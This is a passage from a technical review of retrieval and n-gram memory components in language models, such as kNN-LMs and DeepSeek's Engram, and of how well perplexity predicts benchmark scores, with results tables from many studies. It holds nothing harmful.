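Other experiments suggest that nearest-neighbour retrieval can do more than repeat stored phrases. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) invented a village called Macondo, where 500 parents each have one to five children. The training sentences always include an irrelevant detail, as in "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The test sentences leave it out, as in "Sal Gougis is the parent of Montgomery".

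The difference, which a reader would hardly notice, had a large effect on the largest GPT-2. After training on these sentences, its average loss on the children's names was 3.50 nats, compared with 0.96 for a perfect model. (The loss can't be zero, because nobody can know which of several children a sentence will name.) Retrieval from the same training sentences reduced the loss to 3.17. Retrieval lowered the loss at every stage of training that Chiang and colleagues recorded, and results with Mistral-7B were similar.

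The datastore contained only text the network had already been trained on, with no exact copy of the test sentences, so retrieval helped the model apply what it had learned to a new wording. However, the improvement closed only about an eighth of the gap to a perfect model, and the experiment measured the probability of names in artificial sentences. Recalling a fact when a clause is missing is a useful kind of generalisation, but it differs from working out an answer from several facts.

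Chiang and colleagues couldn't explain why retrieval helped, but they ruled out one possible reason, that the network's last layer can't express the distributions a kNN-LM produces. They found inputs to that layer that reproduced the kNN-LM's predictions almost exactly, so the limitation must lie elsewhere in the network or its training.

They also replaced the datastore with a small neural network, trained to predict the next token from the same stored vectors. The two components changed places depending on the test:

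| Test text | Model alone | With kNN retrieval | With small trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo | 19.66 | 17.69 | 10.76 |
| WikiText | 20.13 | 16.92 | 18.68 |

The nearest-neighbour lookup had lower perplexity than the trained network on ordinary text, but the trained network did far better on Macondo, where the model had to handle a change of wording. A developer who chose between them by perplexity on Wikipedia would pick the lookup, even though it generalised less well on Macondo.

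Grammar is a more realistic case. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested two GPT-2 models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and counted how often each model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Retrieval lowered the larger model's perplexity from 13.68 to 11.60 and raised its accuracy on all three kinds of grammar they tested. The largest gain was on relative clauses, from 65 to 84 percent.

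Nearly all the benefit came from sentences with rare words. In relative clauses with rare words, accuracy rose from 41 to 70 percent. Nishida and colleagues found that retrieval mainly improves predictions of common tokens. The two findings seem to conflict, but both may be right, because the token that determines whether a sentence is grammatical is often a common one, such as "is" or "are", even when the words around it are rare.

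Liu and Kim also found that retrieved examples with the same sentence structure helped most, while searching by word meaning alone was mostly useless. They chose the retrieval settings they report because these gave general gains on sentences with rare words, so the reported gains may be overstated. Like a perplexity test, their test uses supplied sentences and doesn't require the model to write anything.

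### Larger datastores and a trained substitute

Most of these experiments used GPT-2, released in 2019, or models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which were small even when they came out. Two papers from 2025 add new comparisons, but their models aren't much larger.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, measured kNN-LMs built on GPT-2 models of four sizes. On WikiText-103, retrieval lowered the smallest model's perplexity from 24.89 to 15.62 and the largest model's from 14.39 to 11.30. On the same nine memory-intensive tasks that Geng and colleagues used, the average score was 67.24 with retrieval and 67.45 without.

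The same study shows that further training, like retrieval, can lower perplexity without a matching gain in usefulness. Cao and colleagues continued training the models on WikiText-103. This brought the largest GPT-2's perplexity down to 10.16, lower than retrieval did, but the average task score with this method was only 60.84. Further training on a narrow body of text can evidently make a model forget other things, and a perplexity test on that same text won't detect the loss.

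*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a datastore built from about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, roughly eight times the size of Geng and colleagues' larger one. Retrieval raised Llama-2-7B's average on five question-answering benchmarks from 32.81 to 33.16, and Mistral-7B's from 32.12 to 32.57. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, Llama-2 fell from 22.72 to 22.66 and Mistral rose from 20.96 to 21.20. The larger datastore therefore did no noticeable harm, but it brought almost no benefit on HotpotQA.

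Wei and colleagues then trained a billion-parameter network to imitate the neighbours' distribution, and mixed in its predictions instead. HotpotQA scores rose to 25.69 for Llama-2 and 24.14 for Mistral, about three points above each model alone. The network's predictions were added by the same kind of interpolation as the original lookup, so interpolation can't be the only obstacle. However, Wei and colleagues tuned the interpolation weight for the network separately for each task but kept it at 0.1 for the kNN-LM, which may explain some of the advantage.

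## When does a lookup component improve reasoning?

A lookup can also take place early in a network, leaving many layers to use the result. In January 2026, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University reported that one such component, Engram, raised scores on reasoning tests as well as knowledge tests. Engram looks up the last two or three tokens, as older n-gram models do, but it retrieves learned vectors instead of counts.

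Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary Transformers waste computation on recall because they have no efficient way to look anything up. In an example they take from earlier work, a model needs about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its representation of the last word stands for a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana only in the sixth, whereas a table could supply the name almost at once.

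### How Engram works

At each position in the text, Engram goes through these steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. There are nearly 10 billion possible pairs and about a quadrillion possible triples, too many to give each its own row in a table. A hash function, which is a fixed arithmetic formula, therefore turns each pair or triple into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. Two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others.
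3. It joins the 16 rows into one vector, from which learned matrices compute a key k and a value v.
4. It compares the key with h, the network's current representation of the context, to set a gate α between 0 and 1.
5. It adds the gated value to h, and the remaining layers compute on the result.

With h and k scaled to a standard length, d the number of components in each, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the last two steps are:

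α = σ(h · k / √d)

new h = h + α × v

(The full version also mixes in gated values from a few earlier positions.)

A pair such as "the bank" always fetches the same table rows, whether the text is about money or a river, but the gate can use the context to shrink the fetched vector when it doesn't fit. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opened at the ends of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Training adjusts the tables, the matrices and the rest of the network together.

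A kNN-LM adds the next-word predictions from its retrieved neighbours only after the model's last layer. In Geng and colleagues' tests, a stray "10" added this way spoiled an answer about musical instruments.

Engram couldn't have looked up the right number either, because no three tokens identify a question about violins, trombones, a flute and trumpets. If Engram improves reasoning, the improvement must come from what the rest of the network does.

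### Experts traded for memory

To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets it have many parameters without needing much computation. Their MoE-27B had 72 of these experts. For Engram-27B, they replaced 17 of them with a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had 26.7 billion total parameters, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

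Engram lowered validation loss from 1.634 to 1.622 nats, which takes perplexity from 5.12 to 5.06. Its scores rose by more than this small drop in loss would suggest. Geng and colleagues' kNN-LM lowered Llama-2-7B's loss on Wikipedia text by about seven times as much, but the model's GSM8K score fell.

A third model gives a rough idea of what that gain should be worth. Dense-4B, which has no experts or memory, had a loss of 1.768. Going from Dense-4B to MoE-27B lowered the loss by 0.134 and raised the BBH score by 8.1 points. Engram's further 0.012 is 9 percent of that fall, so in proportion it should add about 0.7 points on BBH. The last column of the table does the same sum for each benchmark:

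| Benchmark | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Gain | Gain expected from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points. That is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a related test.)

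The gains on BBH and MMLU are several times what a straight line through two models predicts from the loss, while those on GSM8K and TriviaQA are close to the prediction. Such a line is a crude guide, but the differences between benchmarks are informative. If the tests used the full sets of questions, the BBH and MMLU gains are also more than five standard errors, whereas the GSM8K gain is about one. These errors cover the choice of questions but not variation between training runs, and Cheng and colleagues trained each model once.

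Cheng and colleagues also trained Engram-40B, which has the same experts as Engram-27B and more than three times as much memory. Its loss was 1.610, a further fall of 0.012. The first fall was the same size, but this one came with much smaller benchmark gains. Scores rose by 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.6 on BBH, and fell by 0.1 on MATH. They think the larger memory needed more training, since its advantage in loss was still growing when training stopped.

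### How much memory is too much?

Cheng and colleagues varied how smaller models split their spare parameters between memory and experts, holding total parameters and computation fixed. As memory's share grew, the loss fell and then rose again. At the larger of two sizes, with nearly 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 when all the spare parameters went to experts and 1.7109 when about a fifth went to memory. With about three fifths in memory, it was roughly back to its starting value. The best share for memory was between 20 and 25 percent at both sizes. A lookup table can take over some of the network's recall, but giving it too many parameters leaves too few experts to process the context.

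That optimum minimises loss, and the best split for task scores may be different. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a similar gated memory with 51 billion parameters of n-gram tables. Its technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), describes the same pattern as in Engram-40B. Enlarging the set of n-grams kept lowering the loss, but task scores levelled off. With a fixed number of parameters, the split that gave the lowest loss did not give the best scores, so a developer who sized the memory by perplexity alone would choose the wrong amount.

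### The same loss, different abilities

Since Engram-27B also had a slightly lower loss, some of its advantage might come from being a better predictor overall. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by taking a copy of Engram-27B from step 46,000 of its training, when its loss matched that of the finished MoE-27B at step 50,000. They gave both models the same further training on long documents and then tested them on RULER, a set of artificial tasks with 32,000 tokens of context. A copy from step 41,000, with a higher loss, went through the same procedure:

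| Measure | MoE-27B, step 50,000 | Engram-27B, step 46,000 | Engram-27B, step 41,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before long-document training | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| Perplexity on selected tokens of long books | 4.38 | 4.19 | 4.37 |
| Finding several hidden facts at once | 84.2 | 97.0 | 89.5 |
| Following a chain of variables | 77.0 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| Frequent-word extraction | 73.0 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
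| Question answering | 34.5 | 37.5 | 44.0 |
| Finding one hidden fact | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Common-word extraction | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

At equal loss, Engram was much better at finding several facts at once and at following a chain of variables, each defined by an earlier one. It was slightly worse on two tests, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as better on every measure. They suggest that looking up local phrases frees attention, the mechanism that connects distant parts of a text, to handle the wider context.

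The copy from step 46,000 matched MoE-27B's loss on ordinary training text, but it had a lower perplexity on long books. The copy from step 41,000 is a stricter comparison because it predicted long books, papers and code about as well as MoE-27B did. It still scored higher on the first four tests in the table.

Some scores are unstable. The question-answering score fell from 44.0 to 37.5 between the two copies, for no obvious reason. The comparison also covers only long-context tests, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on BBH or MATH would remain at equal loss.

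### Layer 5 does the work of layer 12

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to Engram making the network effectively deeper. If the early layers no longer have to piece together names and stock phrases, more layers are left for everything else.

Applying a network's output layer to the representation at an earlier layer gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped there. Engram's early predictions were closer to its final ones than MoE-27B's were to its own. In a layer-by-layer comparison of the two networks' representations, Engram's layer 5 was most similar to about layer 12 of MoE-27B.

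Both results fit the explanation, but the second comes from the last tokens of named entities, where a table of short phrases should help most. It is weak evidence about tokens in the middle of a calculation. A network could also recognise names in earlier layers without using the layers this frees.

The best position for the memory also fits this explanation. In a 12-layer model, a single memory worked best at layer 2, and the loss rose as the memory moved deeper. At deeper layers, the network has already used earlier layers to process phrases that the table could have supplied. Layer 1 was worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs at least one round of attention to take the context into account.

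Changes that involve no lookup can also produce large gains in accuracy with a tiny change in loss. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes models that pass information between layers along four parallel streams. Letting the context determine how each layer reads from and writes to these streams lowered loss by only 0.002 but raised the average over nine benchmarks by 1.98 points. The gains may come from helping layers make better use of earlier results, and adding a memory is one way to do that.

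### Switching the memory off

To find out what the memory contributes, Cheng and colleagues suppressed its output in a trained model and changed nothing else. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93 percent on reading tests, which supply a passage and ask questions about it, with the highest figure on C3, a Chinese test.

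Cheng and colleagues warn that the network never trained without its memory, so removing it may disrupt abilities that don't depend on the stored content. They therefore focused on facts and reading, the two extremes, and drew no conclusion about reasoning.

Switching off Engram-27B's memory cut its TriviaQA score from 50.7 to about 15. MoE-27B, a matched model that never had a memory, scored 48.8, so it had evidently learned most of the same facts and stored them elsewhere. The switch-off test therefore shows where a model keeps its knowledge rather than how much the memory adds.

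In *Let the Gate Decide*, a study of how to compress these tables, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on two released models. One was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The other was DeepSeek's own, much larger successor, which has 196 billion parameters of memory beside a network of 552 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Setting every row of the tables to zero had these effects:

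| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tables at zero | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Tables at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many about obscure subjects) | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU (Chinese counterpart of MMLU) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

Without the lookup tables, DeepSeek's large model kept 83 percent of its TriviaQA score but only 30 percent of its PopQA score. The small model kept 29 percent of its TriviaQA score. The large model's answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong.

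Chen and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's gate opens wider for rare sequences. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", it was about six times as open on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" as on the common word "The" before them. Nishida and colleagues found the opposite for the kNN-LM, whose neighbours helped most with common tokens. An n-gram memory can store a rare name in its own rows, while a kNN-LM has to find the few relevant contexts among millions of others.

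All four of these benchmarks lean heavily on knowledge, so the test doesn't show what the tables do for reasoning in either model.

### Mixed results elsewhere

The strongest evidence for Engram comes from the people who designed it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, reproduced it at Baidu on two small Transformers without experts. They added the memory on top of the original parameters, which should have favoured Engram. They also tested a version of their own, FactorEngram, which stores single tokens as well and replaces the single gate with a separate one for each component of the memory:

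| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average of seven tasks | Hardest search in a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 23.19 | 48.10 | 22.1 |
| with Engram | 22.29 | 49.06 | 15.0 |
| with FactorEngram | 21.29 | 49.82 | 58.3 |
| 1 billion parameters | 15.57 | 55.61 | 25.7 |
| with Engram | 15.60 | 55.81 | 16.6 |
| with FactorEngram | 15.57 | 55.80 | 44.2 |

At the larger size, Engram had almost no effect on perplexity or the seven tasks, and it made the hardest search worse. This doesn't straightforwardly contradict DeepSeek's results, because the seven tasks test common sense and school science and don't include BBH, MMLU or mathematics. The networks were also much simpler than DeepSeek's, which had four parallel streams with a gate for each. Removing the separate gates was among the changes that increased DeepSeek's loss most.

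FactorEngram raised the score on the hardest search from 25.7 to 44.2 in the larger model without changing WikiText perplexity. In the smaller model, going back to a single gate cut that score from 58.3 to 9.4 and removed nearly all of the gain on the seven tasks. Controlling what the network takes from the memory therefore seems to matter at least as much as having the memory.

*Lngram* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a variant that looks up short sequences of learned codes instead of tokens. The variant raised the average score over five benchmarks by 1.41 points compared with a mixture-of-experts model. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 48.5 to 49.5. The models with lookup used slightly more parameters per token, which may account for a little of the gain.

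N-gram memory was nearly useless in two models from the Metis-1.6 series. According to the series' technical report, *Think Twice* (2026), the larger model had about 1.8 billion parameters of this memory, but training almost closed the gate that controlled its use. By the end of training, the gate was never more than 0.0141 open, so removing the memory would barely affect the model.

The report suggests that the table added little because the models' first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens. That can't be a complete explanation, because most layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also combine neighbouring tokens, and that model scored a third lower on PopQA without its tables. But its tables are nearly 30 times larger, so they can hold many more rare facts. The next Metis model will have a table of 50 billion parameters to store such facts.

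### Adding memory to a finished model

Engram and its variants learn together with the network. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, instead added Engram-style memory to two finished models and tested them on biology and chemistry. The biology tasks involve laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. Scores are percentages:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | With memory | Qwen3-8B | With memory |
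|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a protocol's steps in order | 22 | 22 | 39 | 43 |
| Answering questions about a protocol | 46 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Spotting errors in a protocol | 56 | 56 | 60 | 61 |
| Editing a molecule as instructed | 27 | 31 | 43 | 43 |
| Understanding a molecule's structure | 63 | 56 | 52 | 53 |

The chemistry scores varied by roughly 4 to 11 points between runs, so the apparent changes in them may be noise. The biology scores were steadier, and memory clearly lowered one of them. After light further training on the subject, Qwen3-8B answered 60 percent of the protocol questions correctly without memory but only 39 percent with it.

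Bi and colleagues found that the same memory improved some answers and made others worse. In chemistry, it raised scores by 4.7 points on questions where the original model had made reasoning errors, but lowered them by about 4 points on questions where the model's answers changed from one attempt to the next. The best placement also depended on the task. The model spotted errors best with memory in the last layers, answered questions best with memory in the middle layers, and ordered steps best with no memory.

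They therefore built a router that determines from the question whether to use the memory, in which layers and how strongly. With the router, Qwen3-8B reached 61 percent on the protocol questions and 63 percent on spotting errors. The router's settings differed by task and model, so the gains are less certain to carry over to new tasks.

Some of the benefit may not require stored knowledge. In Qu, Dong and colleagues' *NGM* (2026), the "memory" is the average of the network's own vectors for the last few tokens. A gate weights this average by its similarity to the current representation and adds it back in a few layers. Although the method uses no lookup table and no training, it raised the average score across ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all six models tested.

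Since this method adds no new facts, the gains must come from giving later layers renewed access to the exact words they are processing. On BBH, the gains were only 0.2 to 0.6 points, compared with 5.0 for Engram. Much of the rise in the averages came from small tests of programming and graduate-level science, where a few questions make a large difference. Adding local information again therefore explains at most a small part of Cheng and colleagues' result, unless the effect is much larger in a network trained with it.

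### Passages in the prompt

A system can also search for relevant passages and place them in the prompt before the question, which is the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike Engram, this search can use the whole question instead of the last three tokens, and it returns text that every layer can read. In the musical instruments example, a model could ignore the "10" in a passage about the number of possible strings because the passage has nothing to do with violins.

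In reading tests, the prompt always contains the right passage, so the results show what this can achieve when the search is perfect. They also show that having the passage isn't enough. On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic with figures from a paragraph, Dense-4B scored 41.6, MoE-27B 55.7 and Engram-27B 59.0. All three received the same paragraphs and used the same number of parameters per token, so the 17-point range reflects how well each could use the passage.

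A real search also returns irrelevant or misleading passages, and contamination can inflate the score. Reading tests are designed to avoid both problems, so they can't show how often adding retrieved passages to the prompt would help in practice.

The two kinds of lookup probably complement each other. Cheng and colleagues' model could still read a passage with its memory switched off, and the memory helped it find several facts in a long text. A model that is better at this should also make better use of retrieved passages, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test Engram with a search system.

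### Which differences matter?

The best-supported difference between Engram and a kNN-LM is that Engram's network can process what the lookup returns. An early lookup can save later layers some work while still leaving them to decide the answer. Magnusson and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since word counts lowered the loss more when they entered at the network's input than when they were mixed in at the output. But none of these studies trained one memory and tested it in both positions on reasoning tasks. Mixing at the output can also help, since Wei and colleagues' trained substitute for a datastore raised HotpotQA scores that way.

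Removing the gate was among the changes that raised Engram's loss most, and FactorEngram's finer gates improved task scores. A kNN-LM with a fixed weight has no such gate, so it gives its neighbours the same influence whether or not they are relevant.

Training the memory and the network together probably matters too. The clearest gains in reasoning come from models trained with their memory from the start, while Bi and colleagues added memory to finished models, with mixed effects. However, the two groups of models also differed in size, training data and tasks. The Metis models and Baidu's reproduction show that joint training alone isn't enough to improve reasoning.

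The evidence is weakest for the claim that BBH scores rose because of greater effective depth. A direct test would be to remove layers from Engram-27B, or add them to MoE-27B, until the two models had the same BBH score. If effective depth is the cause, the number of layers removed or added should be close to the seven or so that separate the two models' representations of names.

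## How well does perplexity predict benchmark scores across ordinary models?

Most language models have neither a datastore nor an n-gram memory. Among these models, which differ in size, training data and training method, those with lower perplexity usually score higher on benchmarks. Perplexity predicts scores well enough to separate good models from poor ones, but it is less reliable when the models are close in quality, when their training data differ a lot, or when the task is unusual.

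### Thirty-one models, twelve benchmarks

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models from organisations such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. They measured how well each model predicted web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters or more of each. They chose the newest text they could find to limit contamination. They reported results in bits per character, which, like bits per byte, can be compared across models with different tokenizers.

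They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Average scores had a correlation of −0.93 with average bits per character, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Individual benchmarks did about as well when the text was on a similar subject:

| Benchmark | Text used to measure prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Web pages | −0.951 |
| DS-1000 (data-science programming) | Python code | −0.946 |
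| MMLU | Textbooks | −0.930 |
| MMLU | Web pages | −0.890 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Web pages | −0.881 |

The MMLU figures come from an unusual version of the test. The models received each question without its answer options, and the software chose the option whose text had the highest probability. Huang and colleagues did this because some developers train their models on multiple-choice questions, which can inflate scores. This method also makes MMLU more like a perplexity test, so the correlation may be weaker for the usual version.

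The mathematics results exclude three Qwen models that scored above the fitted line and gave suspiciously high probabilities to problems from GSM8K and MATH, a sign of contamination. Excluding them was reasonable, but it means the correlation holds for models whose benchmark scores are already trustworthy. A model far above the line may have trained on the test, so the line could also help detect contamination.

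The correlations for MMLU and TriviaQA are based on 19 models, because the specialised coding and mathematics models were tested only in their own area. If the 19 models were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of −0.89 would run from about −0.96 to −0.73. Several belong to the same family, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Even when the correlation is strong, bits per character is a poor way to choose between two closely matched models, though it can distinguish a weak model from a strong one. On the three knowledge benchmarks in the table, scores typically lay about 2 points from the line. If those errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model predicted to lead by 5 points is actually ahead about 96 percent of the time. With a predicted lead of 1 point, that falls to 64 percent.

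### One curve for each training corpus

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, set out to find which differences between models change the relation between loss and task performance. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Instead of accuracy, they measured the loss on the correct answer when the model had the question in its context. For models trained on the same corpus, this formula fitted well:

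task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that models trained on that corpus can reach on the text, and E₂ is the lowest they can reach on the task. K and κ set the shape of the curve.

Changing the training corpus moved the curve a long way. Changing the tokenizer usually moved it slightly, and model size, context length and the training settings they tried made almost no difference. Architecture had little effect either, even though they compared Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. These are some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters:

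| Training corpus | Model | Average loss on text | Average loss on tasks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The two Llama models with a text loss of 3.58 had very different losses on MMLU answers. The loss was 2.24 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational content, and 5.33 for the one trained on C4, a more general collection. The models trained on the Pile predicted text best, but were far worse on MMLU than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

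Architecture was not entirely irrelevant. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama predicted text slightly better than Mamba but had a higher average loss on the tasks.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity–capability correspondence. As they define it, models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, provided that their training data are the same. For a given corpus and task there is then a single function f:

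score = f(loss)

The function f stays the same when a developer changes the model's size, architecture or training settings. The definition doesn't require f to rise steadily as loss falls. It could stay flat for a long time and then jump, or even fall, and models with equal loss would still have equal scores.

If loss predicts benchmark scores, a developer can compare two architectures by training small models on the same data and comparing their losses, without running benchmarks that small models would fail. Lourie and colleagues tried this on the old question of whether a Transformer should rescale the numbers passing through it before or after each layer's main computation. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much computation as training 65,536 models with 4 million, so they could train hundreds of small ones. On several easy benchmarks, both designs fell on the same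 curve of accuracy against loss.

They treat the correspondence as an assumption that researchers should check each time, and they warn that changing the training data breaks it.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested an intermediate case, in which models trained on the same source text in different ways. Some models made one pass over the corpus, some made up to 64, and others also trained on paraphrases that a small language model had written as questions, tables or FAQs. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against bits per byte on held-out text, all the runs fell on a single curve.

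Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that nothing else about a training run would help predict it. This goes further than their evidence, because all the text came from one corpus, the curve shows averages, and the largest model had only 600 million parameters. Models of that size score close to chance on GSM8K, so for this and similar tests the researchers measured the loss on reference answers instead.

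### The perfect lookup table

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found models with the same loss and training data that performed differently on downstream tasks. They generated text from artificial grammars, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. Their models predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides, whereas most of the other studies used left-to-right models.

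After training, they froze each model and trained a simple classifier to read grammatical categories from its internal representations. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training included an extra objective, designed to spoil the representations without raising the loss. The third entry was an imaginary lookup table, whose representation of a sentence was simply the list of correct probabilities for the missing word:

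| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table had the worst scores despite having the best possible loss. Loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, while the classifier used its internal representations. In three artificial languages, larger models' representations also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than those of smaller models with the same loss.

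A simpler language shows how this can happen. Every sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model has to fill in a missing one. It can count how many more brackets there are of one kind than the other, or memorise the answer for each sentence using many random features. Both solutions predict perfectly, but only the counting solution makes it easy for a classifier to determine how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is. Liu and colleagues proved that the counting solution is "flatter", meaning that small changes to its parameters raise the loss less, and that a standard training method tends to drift towards flat solutions once the loss has stopped falling.

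The result applies less directly to a test like MMLU, where the software reads the model's output probabilities. Two models that gave identical probabilities after every possible prompt would get the same score. But real models with equal average loss give different probabilities, and developers often train a model further before using it, so its internal representations matter.

Two recent studies found smaller exceptions in more realistic training. One, *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), compared several methods that save memory by restricting the matrices a network can learn or the updates to them. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every model size. CoLA was not among the best two on perplexity at 130 and 350 million parameters, but it led in several task categories. Perplexity still predicted results well overall. Across 90 checkpoints, predictions based on it had a correlation of about 0.87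 with the actual results. Adding eight measurements of the network's parameters and loss surface raised the correlation to between 0.90 and 0.91.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small during training. The value that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best scores on reasoning tasks after further training. Even with fixed data, the training method can change how well a model with a given loss scores on benchmarks, although the effects in both studies look much smaller than those of changing the corpus.

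### Community posts and comment threads

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, show how large the effect of the corpus can be. They trained Korean models with 1.3 billion parameters on seven different kinds of text. All the models had the same vocabulary, and the researchers measured perplexity on the same mixture of all seven kinds. The prompts for each task included solved examples, from 4 to 70 of them:

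| Training text | Perplexity | Judging film reviews | Reading questions | Topics of headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 69.3 | 60.7 |
| Community sites | 171 | 57.8 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Question-and-answer sites | 188 | 54.7 | 19.0 | 9.2 |
| Comment threads | 225 | 79.8 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| Five public datasets | 226 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| News | 235 | 50.7 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Encyclopedias | 549 | 53.8 | 11.9 | 28.0 |

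The model trained on community sites had the second-best perplexity, but it was barely better than chance at judging film reviews. The model trained on comment threads had a much higher perplexity but judged four in five reviews correctly. When the models are ranked by perplexity and by score, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.68 for film reviews, 0.61 for reading questions and only 0.07 for headlines.

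Perplexity was a better guide to performance in other results from the same study. The community-sites model was far better than the comments model at translating English into Korean. Without solved examples in the prompt, it also beat the comments model on film reviews, by 69.4 to 57.7, and on headlines. Its main weakness was in learning from examples in its prompt, an ability that average loss on ordinary text evidently does little to predict. Shin and colleagues also found that perplexity and accuracy moved together as any one model was trained.

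The models differed much less after the researchers trained them further on each task. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports the same for models with substantially different perplexities, so a perplexity gap can also exaggerate the difference users would notice.

### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Most of the encouraging results concern averages or well-known benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, went up and down, got worse, varied erratically or showed no trend.

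This finding is about forecasting, and much of it is compatible with the perplexity–capability correspondence. If every model fails a task until its loss reaches 2.5 and succeeds below that, loss completely determines the score, but nobody could have predicted the jump by looking only at models with a loss of 3. Erratic scores are harder to reconcile with the correspondence because models with similar losses got different results, though small test sets can produce some of that variation by chance.

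For computer code, researchers disagree about the shape of the curve relating bits per character to benchmark scores. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer coding models on a wider range of tasks, including repairing and explaining programs. They found no clear relation between bits per character and the scores that developers had published, partly because of formatting problems. On one benchmark, the software could extract no code from 136 of the answers given by StarCoder2-3B, a small model. After brief training on 4,995 examples that taught the expected format, that number fell to 1.

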